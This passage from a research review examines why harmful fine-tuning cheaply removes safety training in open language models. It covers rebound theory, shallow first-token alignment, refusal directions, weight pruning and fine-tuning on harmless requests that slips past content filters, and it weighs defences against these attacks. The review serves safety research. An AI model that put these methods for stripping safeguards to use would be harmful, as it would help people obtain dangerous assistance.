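Ji and colleagues tested resistance by asking whether a model learns its earlier behaviour more easily than its later behaviour. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama-2 7B and 13B, and Llama-3 8B) and saved a copy after each third of the training. Each copy then answered held-out prompts. They trained a later copy on an earlier copy's answers (going back) and the earlier copy on the later copy's answers (going forward). They did this separately with a general instruction dataset (Alpaca), questions that test truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and safe responses from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers to risky questions.

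The table gives the training loss for the first and last copies. Each cell lists the loss for going back, then the loss for going forward.

| Training data | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safe) | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

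Going back had the lower loss in all nine cases and in the 18 comparisons between neighbouring copies, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. For the safety data, going back lowered the loss by 0.3% to 5.4% in the Llama-2 models and by up to 17% in Llama-3. The smallest gap in the experiment was between losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721.

A lower loss can also have causes other than a pull towards pretraining. The later copy was relearning answers close to those it gave when it was the earlier copy, while the earlier copy had to learn something new. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, and the earlier copy may write more predictable answers. Even if the lower loss did reflect a pull towards pretraining, we could learn little about harmful fine-tuning from the experiment, because its safety comparisons used only copies trained on safe responses, and none of its models were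 trained to comply with harmful requests.

### Rebound after different amounts of safety training

The rebound experiments more closely resemble an attack. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe responses from the BeaverTails dataset. They then trained each resulting model on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe responses from the same dataset. They measured safety as the average score that a separately trained rating model gave to answers to held-out prompts. In a parallel experiment, they trained on positive and then negative film reviews, and measured the share of the model's own reviews that a classifier judged positive.

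The models trained on more safe data started out safer than the others, but they lost their safety faster at first and ended up less safe. The pattern was the same for the film reviews. In Ji and colleagues' theory, safety falls fast at first because a model far from its pretrained behaviour returns to it quickly, and the fall slows later because a model that has nearly returned is hard to change further. The researchers also found rebound when they reversed the order and trained on the undesirable data first, and when they used DPO and other training methods instead of supervised fine-tuning.

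The more striking result is that the models with more safety training ended up less safe, which means that the curves cross. These models would have fallen to a safety threshold below the crossing point after fewer unsafe examples. A return to pretraining doesn't explain this, because models returning to the same earlier behaviour should end up in the same place. Something other than their starting scores must have differed.

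One possible explanation is practice with the task. All these models began as base models, and the safe and unsafe responses came from the same collection and had the same format. A model trained on 10,000 safe examples had learned much more about answering such questions than one trained on 1,000, so it may have picked up the unsafe answers more easily. The same may be true of a model that had already written thousands of reviews. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include models trained to answer questions but not to be safe.

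Ji and colleagues also tested whether rebound grows with model size and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their safety faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining in three copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, as the theory's emphasis on dataset size suggests. This evidence is thin, however, since the last copy was trained on only 50% more text than the first. Larger models also generally learn more from each example, which may explain some of the effect of size, and Ji and colleagues note that the larger Qwen models responded more strongly to both positive and negative data. They leave the question of how much elasticity grows with scale to future work.

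In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether further fine-tuning moves aligned models back towards their pretrained versions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, comparing examples that called for large changes to the weights with examples that called for moderate ones. They then measured how much each model's output probabilities differed from those of its pretrained and aligned versions. The large-change examples left Qwen closer to its pretrained version than the moderate examples did (0.14 against 0.18) and further from its aligned version (0.25 against 0.17). They also made Qwen less safe, with 18.4% of harmful requests succeeding, compared with 5.8% after the moderate examples and 2.1% before this fine-tuning. Llama showed the same pattern, though even after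 the large-change examples it remained much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51).

These results fit elasticity, and they come from models with full commercial safety training. The direction of the weight changes is weaker evidence. In the last layer, the changes from the large-change examples pointed back towards the pretrained weights only slightly more than those from the moderate ones, and in the middle layers there was no difference. Bach and colleagues also found that many of the large-change examples had very short answers, where an aligned model would normally write at length, so part of the apparent return to earlier behaviour may be a change of format.

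### A rebound force and a driving force

Elasticity describes where a model ends up after training on a mixture of data, but not how individual training steps change it. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) define an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model gives an acceptable response, and derive how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes $S$. The change is the sum of two effects, which they call forces.

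The *driving force* comes from the training data. It is positive if the data resembles the model's own acceptable responses more than its unacceptable ones, and negative if the reverse is true. The *rebound force* comes from the model's current probabilities and works against whichever kind of response the model currently favours. It therefore lowers $S$ in a well-aligned model and raises it in a badly misaligned one. The rebound force is stronger when the model puts most of its probability on a few wordings, which Huang and colleagues call a narrow distribution.

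The rebound force follows from how supervised fine-tuning works. A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. A training step raises the logits of the tokens in the training data and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. If a model begins nearly all its refusals with the same word and that word doesn't appear in the new data, the step lowers that word's logit a lot, which makes most of the model's refusals less likely. If the model spreads its refusals over many openings, each opening has a low probability, so the step lowers each logit only a little.

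The full theorem adds up these effects over every position in a response, and gives most weight to the first few tokens. It uses a matrix called a kernel to describe how training on one token in one context changes the logits in other contexts. Huang and colleagues assume this matrix stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Earlier work supports the assumption for short runs of supervised fine-tuning, but the theorem doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or DPO. They can't measure the two forces directly in a real language model, so their experiments test only whether models behave as the theory predicts.

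### One token, worked through

The formula becomes simple enough to calculate by hand if the response is a single token and training on one token doesn't affect the logits of the others (the kernel is then the identity matrix). Let $a_i$ be the probability of token $i$ among acceptable responses, $h_i$ its probability among harmful ones and $p_i$ its share of the training data. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the score by approximately

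$$\Delta S = \eta\, S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (a_i - h_i)\,p_i \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i h_i^2\right].$$

The first sum is the driving force, and the other two terms make up the rebound force. A sum of squares such as $\sum_i a_i^2$ measures how narrow the distribution is. It equals 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0.1 if the probability is spread evenly over ten tokens.

Suppose a model refuses with probability $S = 0.95$ and its harmful responses are spread evenly over ten tokens. The training data consists only of those ten tokens. We can compare two ways of refusing.

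| | Refusals split 0.9 / 0.1 over two openings | Refusals spread evenly over ten openings |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowness of refusals | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Driving force | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Rebound force | −0.77 | −0.09 |
| Total force | −0.87 | −0.19 |
| Change in $S$, divided by $\eta$ | −0.042 | −0.009 |

The last row is the total force multiplied by $S(1-S)$, which is 0.0475. The two models refuse equally often and train on the same harmful data, but the one with the narrow refusals loses its safety more than four times as fast. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rebound force.

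This may also explain why harmless data can weaken safety. If the training data overlaps with neither the model's usual refusals nor its usual harmful responses, the driving force is close to zero, but the rebound force remains. In the example, the force on the narrow model would still be −0.77, almost as strong as with harmful data.

The next table keeps the narrow refusals and varies $S$. The total force then simplifies to $-0.92\,S$.

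| Starting score $S$ | Change in log-odds, divided by $\eta$ | Change in probability, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.132 |
| 0.80 | −0.74 | −0.118 |
| 0.95 | −0.87 | −0.042 |
| 0.99 | −0.91 | −0.009 |

The log-odds of refusing are $\log\frac{S}{1-S}$, and for a small step they change by the total force times $\eta$. The more aligned model's log-odds fall faster, but its probability of refusing falls more slowly at first, because a shift in log-odds makes little difference to a probability near 1. The probability falls fastest when $S$ is about two thirds. Whether a better-aligned model "deteriorates faster" can therefore depend on whether a researcher plots log-odds or probability.

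Neither kind of speed determines how much training an attack needs. Suppose one model starts at $S = 0.95$ and another at $S = 0.80$, both have the narrow refusals, and the mix of openings stays fixed. When the first model falls to 0.80, it is identical to the second model at its start, so it needs the same training from there. If one measures training as the learning rate times the number of steps, the first model takes 1.9 units to fall from 0.95 to 0.80 and another 2.3 to reach 0.50, while the second takes only the 2.3. A difference in $S$ alone can therefore never reduce the training needed to attack the more aligned model, because however quickly it falls, it has to pass through the less aligned model's starting point.

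For that, some other property has to change as well, and narrowness is one that would do it. Give the model at 0.80 refusals spread over ten openings, and it takes 10.7 units to reach 0.50, compared with 4.2 for the model at 0.95 with narrow refusals. The model that refuses more often is now much cheaper to attack. (In the full formula, the narrow model's openings even out during the attack, because the most common one loses the most. This slows its fall, but it still reaches 0.50 well before the other model.)

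So according to the theory, extra safety training can reduce the harmful fine-tuning an attack needs, but only under certain conditions. Repeatedly training a model on the same stock refusal could make its refusals narrower, while adding safe responses in many styles should make them broader. The variety of the safety training matters more here than the amount. A crossing like the one Ji and colleagues found requires a difference in narrowness or in something else, such as practice with the format.

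### Varying the refusals and the length of training

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. They used base models and first trained them briefly to follow instructions, so that earlier safety training wouldn't confuse the results. Then they taught the models to respond safely to one set of harmful requests in four different ways:

- with the same one-sentence refusal every time;
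- with one of ten similar refusals, chosen at random;
- with safe responses written by another model, Qwen3-8B;
- with those same responses rewritten in ten styles, from technical to poetic.

Finally, they trained each model either on unsafe responses or on ordinary harmless instructions.

Models trained on more varied responses reached higher safety rates initially. At the same safety rate, models trained on narrower responses lost their safety faster when fine-tuned further on either unsafe or harmless data. Comparing models at equal safety removes the problem of different starting points. If two models are equally safe and one loses safety faster all the way down, it will reach any lower threshold with less training. This result is therefore better evidence about how much training an attack needs than a comparison of slopes alone.

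The four kinds of training data differed in more than variety, though. A response written by Qwen3-8B is likely to be longer than a one-line refusal, and may explain the danger or offer an alternative, so the model also had more text to learn from. Huang and colleagues measured safety on the same requests they had used in training, so it is unclear whether variety would help as much on new ones.

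They also varied how long the safety training lasted. They trained each model on about 8,000 BeaverTails prompts with safe responses, saved copies at different points, and then trained every copy on unsafe responses. All the copies quickly returned to the level from before the safety training, however long that training had lasted. This differs from Ji and colleagues' finding that models trained on more safety data end up worse. The result suggests that longer training of the same kind gives little lasting protection, but not that it helps the attacker.

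Harmful fine-tuning can also be reversed quickly. Huang and colleagues trained models on bad advice until they misbehaved in many unrelated situations, then trained them on good advice, and the misbehaviour disappeared within a few steps. Ji and colleagues had reported a similar symmetry. In these experiments, whatever a model had learned most recently was easy to reverse, which counts against any view that models naturally drift back to harmful behaviour.

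### Faster re-alignment

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model really returns to its earlier state, with no trace of the safety training, by adding a third stage. After safety training and its reversal, they picked copies whose safety rate was within half a percentage point of the rate before any safety training. Then they repeated the safety training. Models with a longer first round became safe again faster, although all of them started the third stage with about the same safety rate. The researchers found the same pattern with film reviews and with bad advice, and call it the *rehearsal priming effect*.

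They also looked for the trace directly by measuring, in Gemma-2 2B, the average log probability per token that the reversed copies gave to the original safe responses. In one series of runs, it was −1.376 for the model with no safety training, −1.152 after a first round of 128 steps and −1.041 after 1,024 steps. An average token of the safe responses was therefore about 40% more probable after the longest first round than with no safety training, even though both models gave safe answers equally often. The film reviews showed the same steady rise, but the results for bad advice were noisier. Ji and colleagues' theory treats the return as a movement of the model's whole distribution towards pretraining. That movement alone can't explain a trace that grows with the length of earlier training.

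The reversal restores the score $S$ but does not fully restore the probabilities *within* the safe and unsafe responses. When training returns to the safe data, that data still resembles the responses the model would give if it answered safely, so the driving force is stronger than it was the first time.

The effect makes it easier to restore a model's earlier behaviour, whether safe or harmful. If a customer's fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, the company may be able to restore them with little training. But a model that once learned harmful behaviour and has since been repaired can also relapse quickly, and this risk would not be visible in its ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues therefore advise developers against judging a repaired model by its behaviour alone.

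The theory can't explain harmful fine-tuning as a second exposure to material from pretraining, because its assumption of a stable kernel holds for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. It would apply more naturally to a model that a developer had first fine-tuned to answer every request and only later trained to refuse. In that case, the order of the training stages could make the model easier to attack, whether or not the safety training had sharpened any distinction between good and bad.

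## The view that safety training is cheap to undo because it changes little

The simplest explanation for why harmful fine-tuning takes little training is that safety training changes very little. It leaves the harmful abilities from pretraining in place and adds a small control on when the model uses them, so harmful fine-tuning only has to disable that control.

To put this in terms of attack cost, compare an aligned model $M$ with a model $H$ trained from the same base to be helpful but not to refuse. The view holds that

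$$A(M) = A(H) + c,$$

where $c$, the cost of disabling the control, is small but never negative. A helpful-only model already answers most harmful requests, so $A(H)$ is close to zero and $c$ makes up nearly the whole cost of the attack. On this view, safety training itself never helps the attacker, although training in helpfulness may still leave an aligned model cheaper to attack than its *base* model.

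Researchers have looked for the small change in a few weights, in slight shifts across all the weights, in one direction of the internal states, and in the first words of the output. They have found something in each place, but it is not obvious that they have all found the same mechanism.

### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models, simple enough to inspect, to count how often a given letter, mostly *a*, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*. The models then learned to keep counting *a* and add one, which gives the right answer for a string with three *a*s and four *b*s but fails on most other strings. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored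 the old skill and damaged the new one.

The researchers call such a thin addition a *wrapper*. Wrappers appeared most clearly when the old skill offered a shortcut and the learning rate was low, as it usually is in fine-tuning. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed the models more deeply.

They then tried something closer to safety training. They pretrained language models on children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 44% and 56%, and the control 31%. After 300 steps, they had reached 81% and 69%, and the control 44%. (Nearly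 all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per measurement, so the exact gaps mean little.)

The control shows that the fine-tuned models had kept something from pretraining that sped up their relearning, but not whether the training against twists made relearning harder or easier. Testing that would require a third model that had learned to write twists but had never been trained to avoid them.

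Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found that a model retained abilities after DPO, a method that developers do use for alignment. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and tested toxic language rather than harmful requests. They first located components that make insults and obscenities more likely. DPO then cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left those components almost unchanged. Weights throughout the model also barely changed. Each part had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means no change of direction.

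Instead, many small changes in the earlier layers had together shifted the internal states away from the region that activates the toxic components. When the researchers made seven of these components easier to activate, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no further loss of fluency.

The ability survived in both studies, but the controls on it look quite different. Jain and colleagues found that a few neurons accounted for most of the control, whereas Lee and colleagues found a slight change spread over the whole model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because DPO penalizes drifting away from the original model and ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not.

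### Sparse weights and a single direction

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat, which had full commercial safety training. They estimated how much each weight contributed to safe responses and to ordinary tasks, then identified the weights that mattered only for safety, about 3% of the total. When they removed these weights, the 7B model refused almost none of 100 harmful requests.

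Wei and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild, which is generous for this version of the experiment. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 before. But three of the tests have two possible answers and the others usually have four, so guessing alone would score about 0.38. A fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. With a second method, which removed a few directions from each weight matrix instead of individual weights, the model failed to refuse 71% of the requests while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. Both refusal figures come from searching for refusal phrases, so they don't show how harmful the answers were.

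If harmful fine-tuning worked by overwriting these few weights, freezing them should stop it. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7B model on harmless instructions, which was enough to undo its refusals, while keeping the most safety-relevant weights fixed.

| Share of weights frozen | Not refused after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53% | 91% | 94% |
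| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples but made almost no difference against a hundred, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably creates new pathways around the original safeguard. Damaging the sparse weights is therefore one way to remove the safeguard, but fine-tuning can remove it without damaging them.

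The best-known result of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed steering vectors from harmful and harmless instructions and selected a single direction in the model's internal states. Suppressing that direction stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well, with one responding that yoga could be dangerous. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, suppression cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 95% to 1%, and the share of responses that a classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%.

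General ability hardly declined. Scores on most standard tests fell by less than a point on average, although one model, Qwen 7B, lost six points in mathematics. But all 13 models lost between 1 and 6 points on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. These results are good evidence of separability, which West and Aydin's argument depends on, but the small-control view also predicts them, so they don't favor either explanation.

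Refusal doesn't seem to depend only on this direction. Llama-2 comes with a system prompt, standing instructions that tell it to avoid harmful content. With the direction suppressed, the 7B model complied with 80% of harmful requests without that prompt but only 23% with it, so it could evidently still act on a written request to be safe. Qwen models complied about equally often with or without a system prompt, even when the prompt was Llama-2's.

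Later work has reproduced the finding and added complications. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted such a direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to study how they handle multiple-choice questions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, yet steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. It attributes this to a shared core of features, plus others that shape the style of each kind of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore stop a model refusing while the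 model's internal states still mark the request as harmful.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, looked for the change in the models' output instead. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly affects how a response begins. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

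Write $h_1$ for the first token of a harmful answer to request $x$, and $h_{>1}$ for the rest of it. The probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.6 in a base model, so the answer has a probability of 0.30. If safety training cut the first factor to 0.001 and left the second unchanged, the answer would be 500 times less probable. The model would look very safe in ordinary tests, but it would be just as likely as before to finish a harmful answer once it had started one.

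The measurements largely fit this view. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model's openings were just as predictable. Qi and colleagues then compared each aligned model's next-token predictions with its base model's at each token of harmful answers to the same requests. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

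Base models also needed very little help to look safe. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its response with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. For Gemma it fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. The models had learned in pretraining that text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to help. When the researchers instead gave the aligned Llama-2 model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer harmfully 42% of the time.

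Safety training teaches a model little beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of recovery. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises it.

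Qi and colleagues also tracked harmful fine-tuning step by step. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the examples had by far the highest loss and caused the largest changes to the weights, and the model's predictions changed most at those positions. This fits the view that safety training changes little, and it overlaps with Huang and colleagues' account of rebound, in which narrow refusal openings lose probability fastest. These measurements don't show that the aligned model was easier to corrupt than its base, because a high loss at the first tokens also means that the attacker has to change the model's predictions more.

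### Two remedies that test the explanation

If shallowness causes the weakness, deeper safety training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Attacks that start a harmful answer for the model then worked 3–5% of the time, down from 42–57%. Two other attacks that leave the weights unchanged also succeeded less often, one of them 11% of the time instead of 55%. The model remained almost as good an assistant.

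The more deeply aligned model lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, and in several cases when fine-tuned on harmful data, but it was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. This is some evidence against the idea that shallow alignment explains why fine-tuning attacks take so little training. It isn't decisive, because the researchers could only add a little extra training to a finished model, not align one deeply from the start.

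Their second remedy changes the later fine-tuning rather than the model. It adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the aligned model's, and lets later tokens change much more freely. The table gives the rate of harmful responses to the 330 requests.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-2: ordinary training | Llama-2: first tokens held | Gemma: ordinary training | Gemma: first tokens held |
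|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The models still learned to summarise conversations about as well as before. Much of the effect of these attacks therefore comes from changing how a response opens, at least in ordinary use. A low rate of harmful responses may mean only that the model still opens with a refusal, and is weak evidence of what it would write after a different opening. The penalty also works only where the defender runs the training, because anyone with open weights can leave it out. In 2026, Kazdan and colleagues described an attack that gets past defences limited to the first tokens.

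In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described current models as shallow, although its training method moved the difference between aligned and unaligned models away from the first tokens.

### Attacks that disable different parts

The small-control view is simplest if there is one control and every attack switches it off. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing two kinds of fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One used ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other used ten examples that contain no harmful request but teach the model to see itself as an obedient assistant. Both raised the average harm score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5, so the two attacks would have looked the same to anyone who saw only the outputs.

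Leong and colleagues divided a refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. In the aligned model, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal states from about layer 14 of 32 onwards. After training on harmful answers, the classifier still worked in the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped sharply after layer 19. After the obedience training, it worked as well as before through the final layer, so that model still recognised harmful requests even though it no longer refused them.

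Both attacks made words such as "Sorry" less likely as a first token, but training on harmful answers lowered those words' scores by an average of 7.0, compared with 3.9 for obedience training. Part of the larger drop came from layers that obedience training did not affect.

The results from completing a refusal are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that safety training adds only a small control over the first tokens. Even when given the first 50 tokens of a refusal, the attacked models produced unsafe content about half as often as with no refusal, and the model with obedience training did worse than the other. If the attacks had only disabled that control, the attacked models should have behaved like their base models, which mostly stay safe once a refusal has been started. In Qi and colleagues' test, a few words of refusal cut the Llama-2 base model's rate of unsafe content to between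 3% and 24% of its usual level. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is large. Harmful fine-tuning seems to remove a safeguard and also teach the model a new habit of complying regardless of what it has just written.

### Unlearning refusal on harmless requests

If harmful fine-tuning mostly disables a control, then training the model against its own tendency to refuse should be enough, even without harmful content. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three newer models in *Safety Offset Learning*. They reworded harmless instructions so that the aligned model was more likely to refuse them, and paired them with the original harmless answers. A content filter flagged none of these examples. They then scored the fine-tuned models' responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

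| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary harmless requests | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| harmless requests the model tended to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| harmful requests with harmful answers | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The models learned to stop refusing by training on harmless requests, and they then stopped refusing harmful ones too. The training data contained nothing harmful, so any harmful content they produced must have come from earlier training.

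The effect transferred only when the model initially refused the harmless requests often enough and had no easy way to tell them apart from other requests. Wang and colleagues tested these conditions separately by adding refusal-provoking words to harmless instructions. When the words always came at the end, the 8B model refused 94% of the instructions before training but failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests afterwards. It could learn to ignore words in that position and leave its other refusals unchanged. When the same words were scattered through the instructions, it refused 91% before training and failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests afterwards. With a single scattered word, it refused only 33% before training and failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests afterwards. Each figure comes from one training run, so only the large differences are meaningful.

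A further experiment varied only the first condition. The researchers prepared four versions of the same 100 harmless requests, which the 8B model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. Training on these versions gave harm scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The answers were identical in all four sets, so the difference must come from the requests, most likely because the training had to overcome more refusal in some sets than in others.

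However, a model can refuse few harmful requests without giving very harmful answers. In one series of runs, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse reached 94%, but its average harm score was only 2.47. Training on harmful answers raised the scores above 4.5. Removing refusals explains part of the effect of harmful fine-tuning, and training on harmful answers adds a good deal more, which agrees with what Leong and colleagues found inside the model.

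Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance in the weights, but the evidence for one is weak. In the weights where their training differed most from ordinary harmless training, its changes had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the changes from one harmful dataset and 0.23 with those from another, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for ordinary training.

### Where the three views predict different results

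All three views imply that harmful fine-tuning should take little effort, so finding that it does isn't evidence for one view over the others. The views imply different results for other measurements.

| | A clear direction to reverse | A fast return to earlier behaviour | A small control |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training | makes the attack cheaper | makes safety fall faster at first; makes the attack cheaper only if something else changes too, such as the variety of refusals | makes little difference to the cost, or raises it slightly |
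| Harm after the attack | can exceed the level before safety training | returns to that level | matches a helpful model that never learned to refuse |
| Training on harmless requests that the model already answers | has little effect | weakens safety if refusals are narrow | has little effect |

The evidence on fine-tuning with harmless data is mixed. Training on ordinary harmless requests left all three of Wang and colleagues' models almost as safe as before, which fits the small-control view. But in Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on summaries of conversations raised Llama-2's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%, but barely changed Gemma's. Nothing suggests that Llama-2 had been refusing to summarise conversations, so its loss of safety looks more like the erosion of a narrow refusal.

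The small-control view also implies that safeguards should last longer if the model loses the ability to produce harmful text. Orgad and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removed weights that their models used to produce such text and then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended with a StrongREJECT score of 0.04, compared with 0.30 when it kept all its weights. The scores were 0.08 instead of 0.20 for the 14B Qwen2.5 model and 0.15 instead of 0.22 for the 32B one. The harmful ability evidently affects the outcome, though much less in the largest model. Ji and colleagues' theory could also fit these results, since it requires harmful material from pretraining for the model to return to.

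Even if safety training adds only a small control, more of it could make *accidental* damage worse. Safety training that makes a model overcautious causes it to refuse some harmless requests, and a customer's data may well contain such requests paired with good answers. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this data weakens safety more if the model refused the requests more often before fine-tuning. They varied the requests but used the same model, so an experiment that fine-tunes several increasingly cautious models on the same harmless data would still be needed to show that the effect carries over.

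## Whether safety training creates the internal separation

The alignment paradox depends on two claims about what happens inside a model. The first is that safety training makes harmful behaviour easier to separate from the model's other abilities, and the second is that this makes harmful fine-tuning easier. Researchers have found good evidence for a limited version of the first claim, but the second is still largely an inference.

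### The weights that produce harmful answers

The main evidence that safety training increases separability comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Orgad and colleagues wanted to know which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once nothing makes it refuse. They collected harmful answers from each model with its safeguards disabled, and computed the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. They then scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

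$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}.$$

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, so a weight with a negative score helps produce the answer. If a weight has a score of −0.1, removing it makes the answer about 10% less probable.

A weight that helps a model write malware may also help it write ordinary software. The researchers therefore scored all the weights again on answers to harmless instructions, ignoring the sign, and kept the ones that mattered most for those answers. They then *pruned* the remaining top-scoring harmful weights, meaning they set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, they removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

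Pruning lowered StrongREJECT scores under every type of jailbreak tested. The hardest test disabled the model's refusals and supplied the first words of a harmful answer. In that test, pruning cut Llama's score on new requests by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The models kept most of their general ability but became more cautious. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2% before pruning.

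Two control experiments suggest that the result reflects something about harmful answers rather than about pruning. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. When the researchers tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, the model's ability to give harmful answers declined roughly in step with its knowledge, so the method evidently can't isolate every ability.

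Pruning weights selected with one type of harmful request also reduced other types of harm. The tests excluded examples that belonged to both types. For example, pruning weights selected with malware requests reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. These subjects require very different knowledge, so the shared weights probably contribute to something more general, such as continuing an answer that the model has learned to avoid.

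### Before and after safety training

To test whether safety training creates the separation, Orgad and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions. They disabled refusals only in the instruction-trained models. They then pruned more and more weights and recorded how far harm fell before the model lost a given amount of accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. A larger fall indicates that the harmful ability is more separable. The table gives the largest reduction in harm for an accuracy loss of at most 10 percentage points.

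| Model | Harmful answer started for the model | Refusals disabled as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 57% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 97% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, aligned | 96% | 97% |
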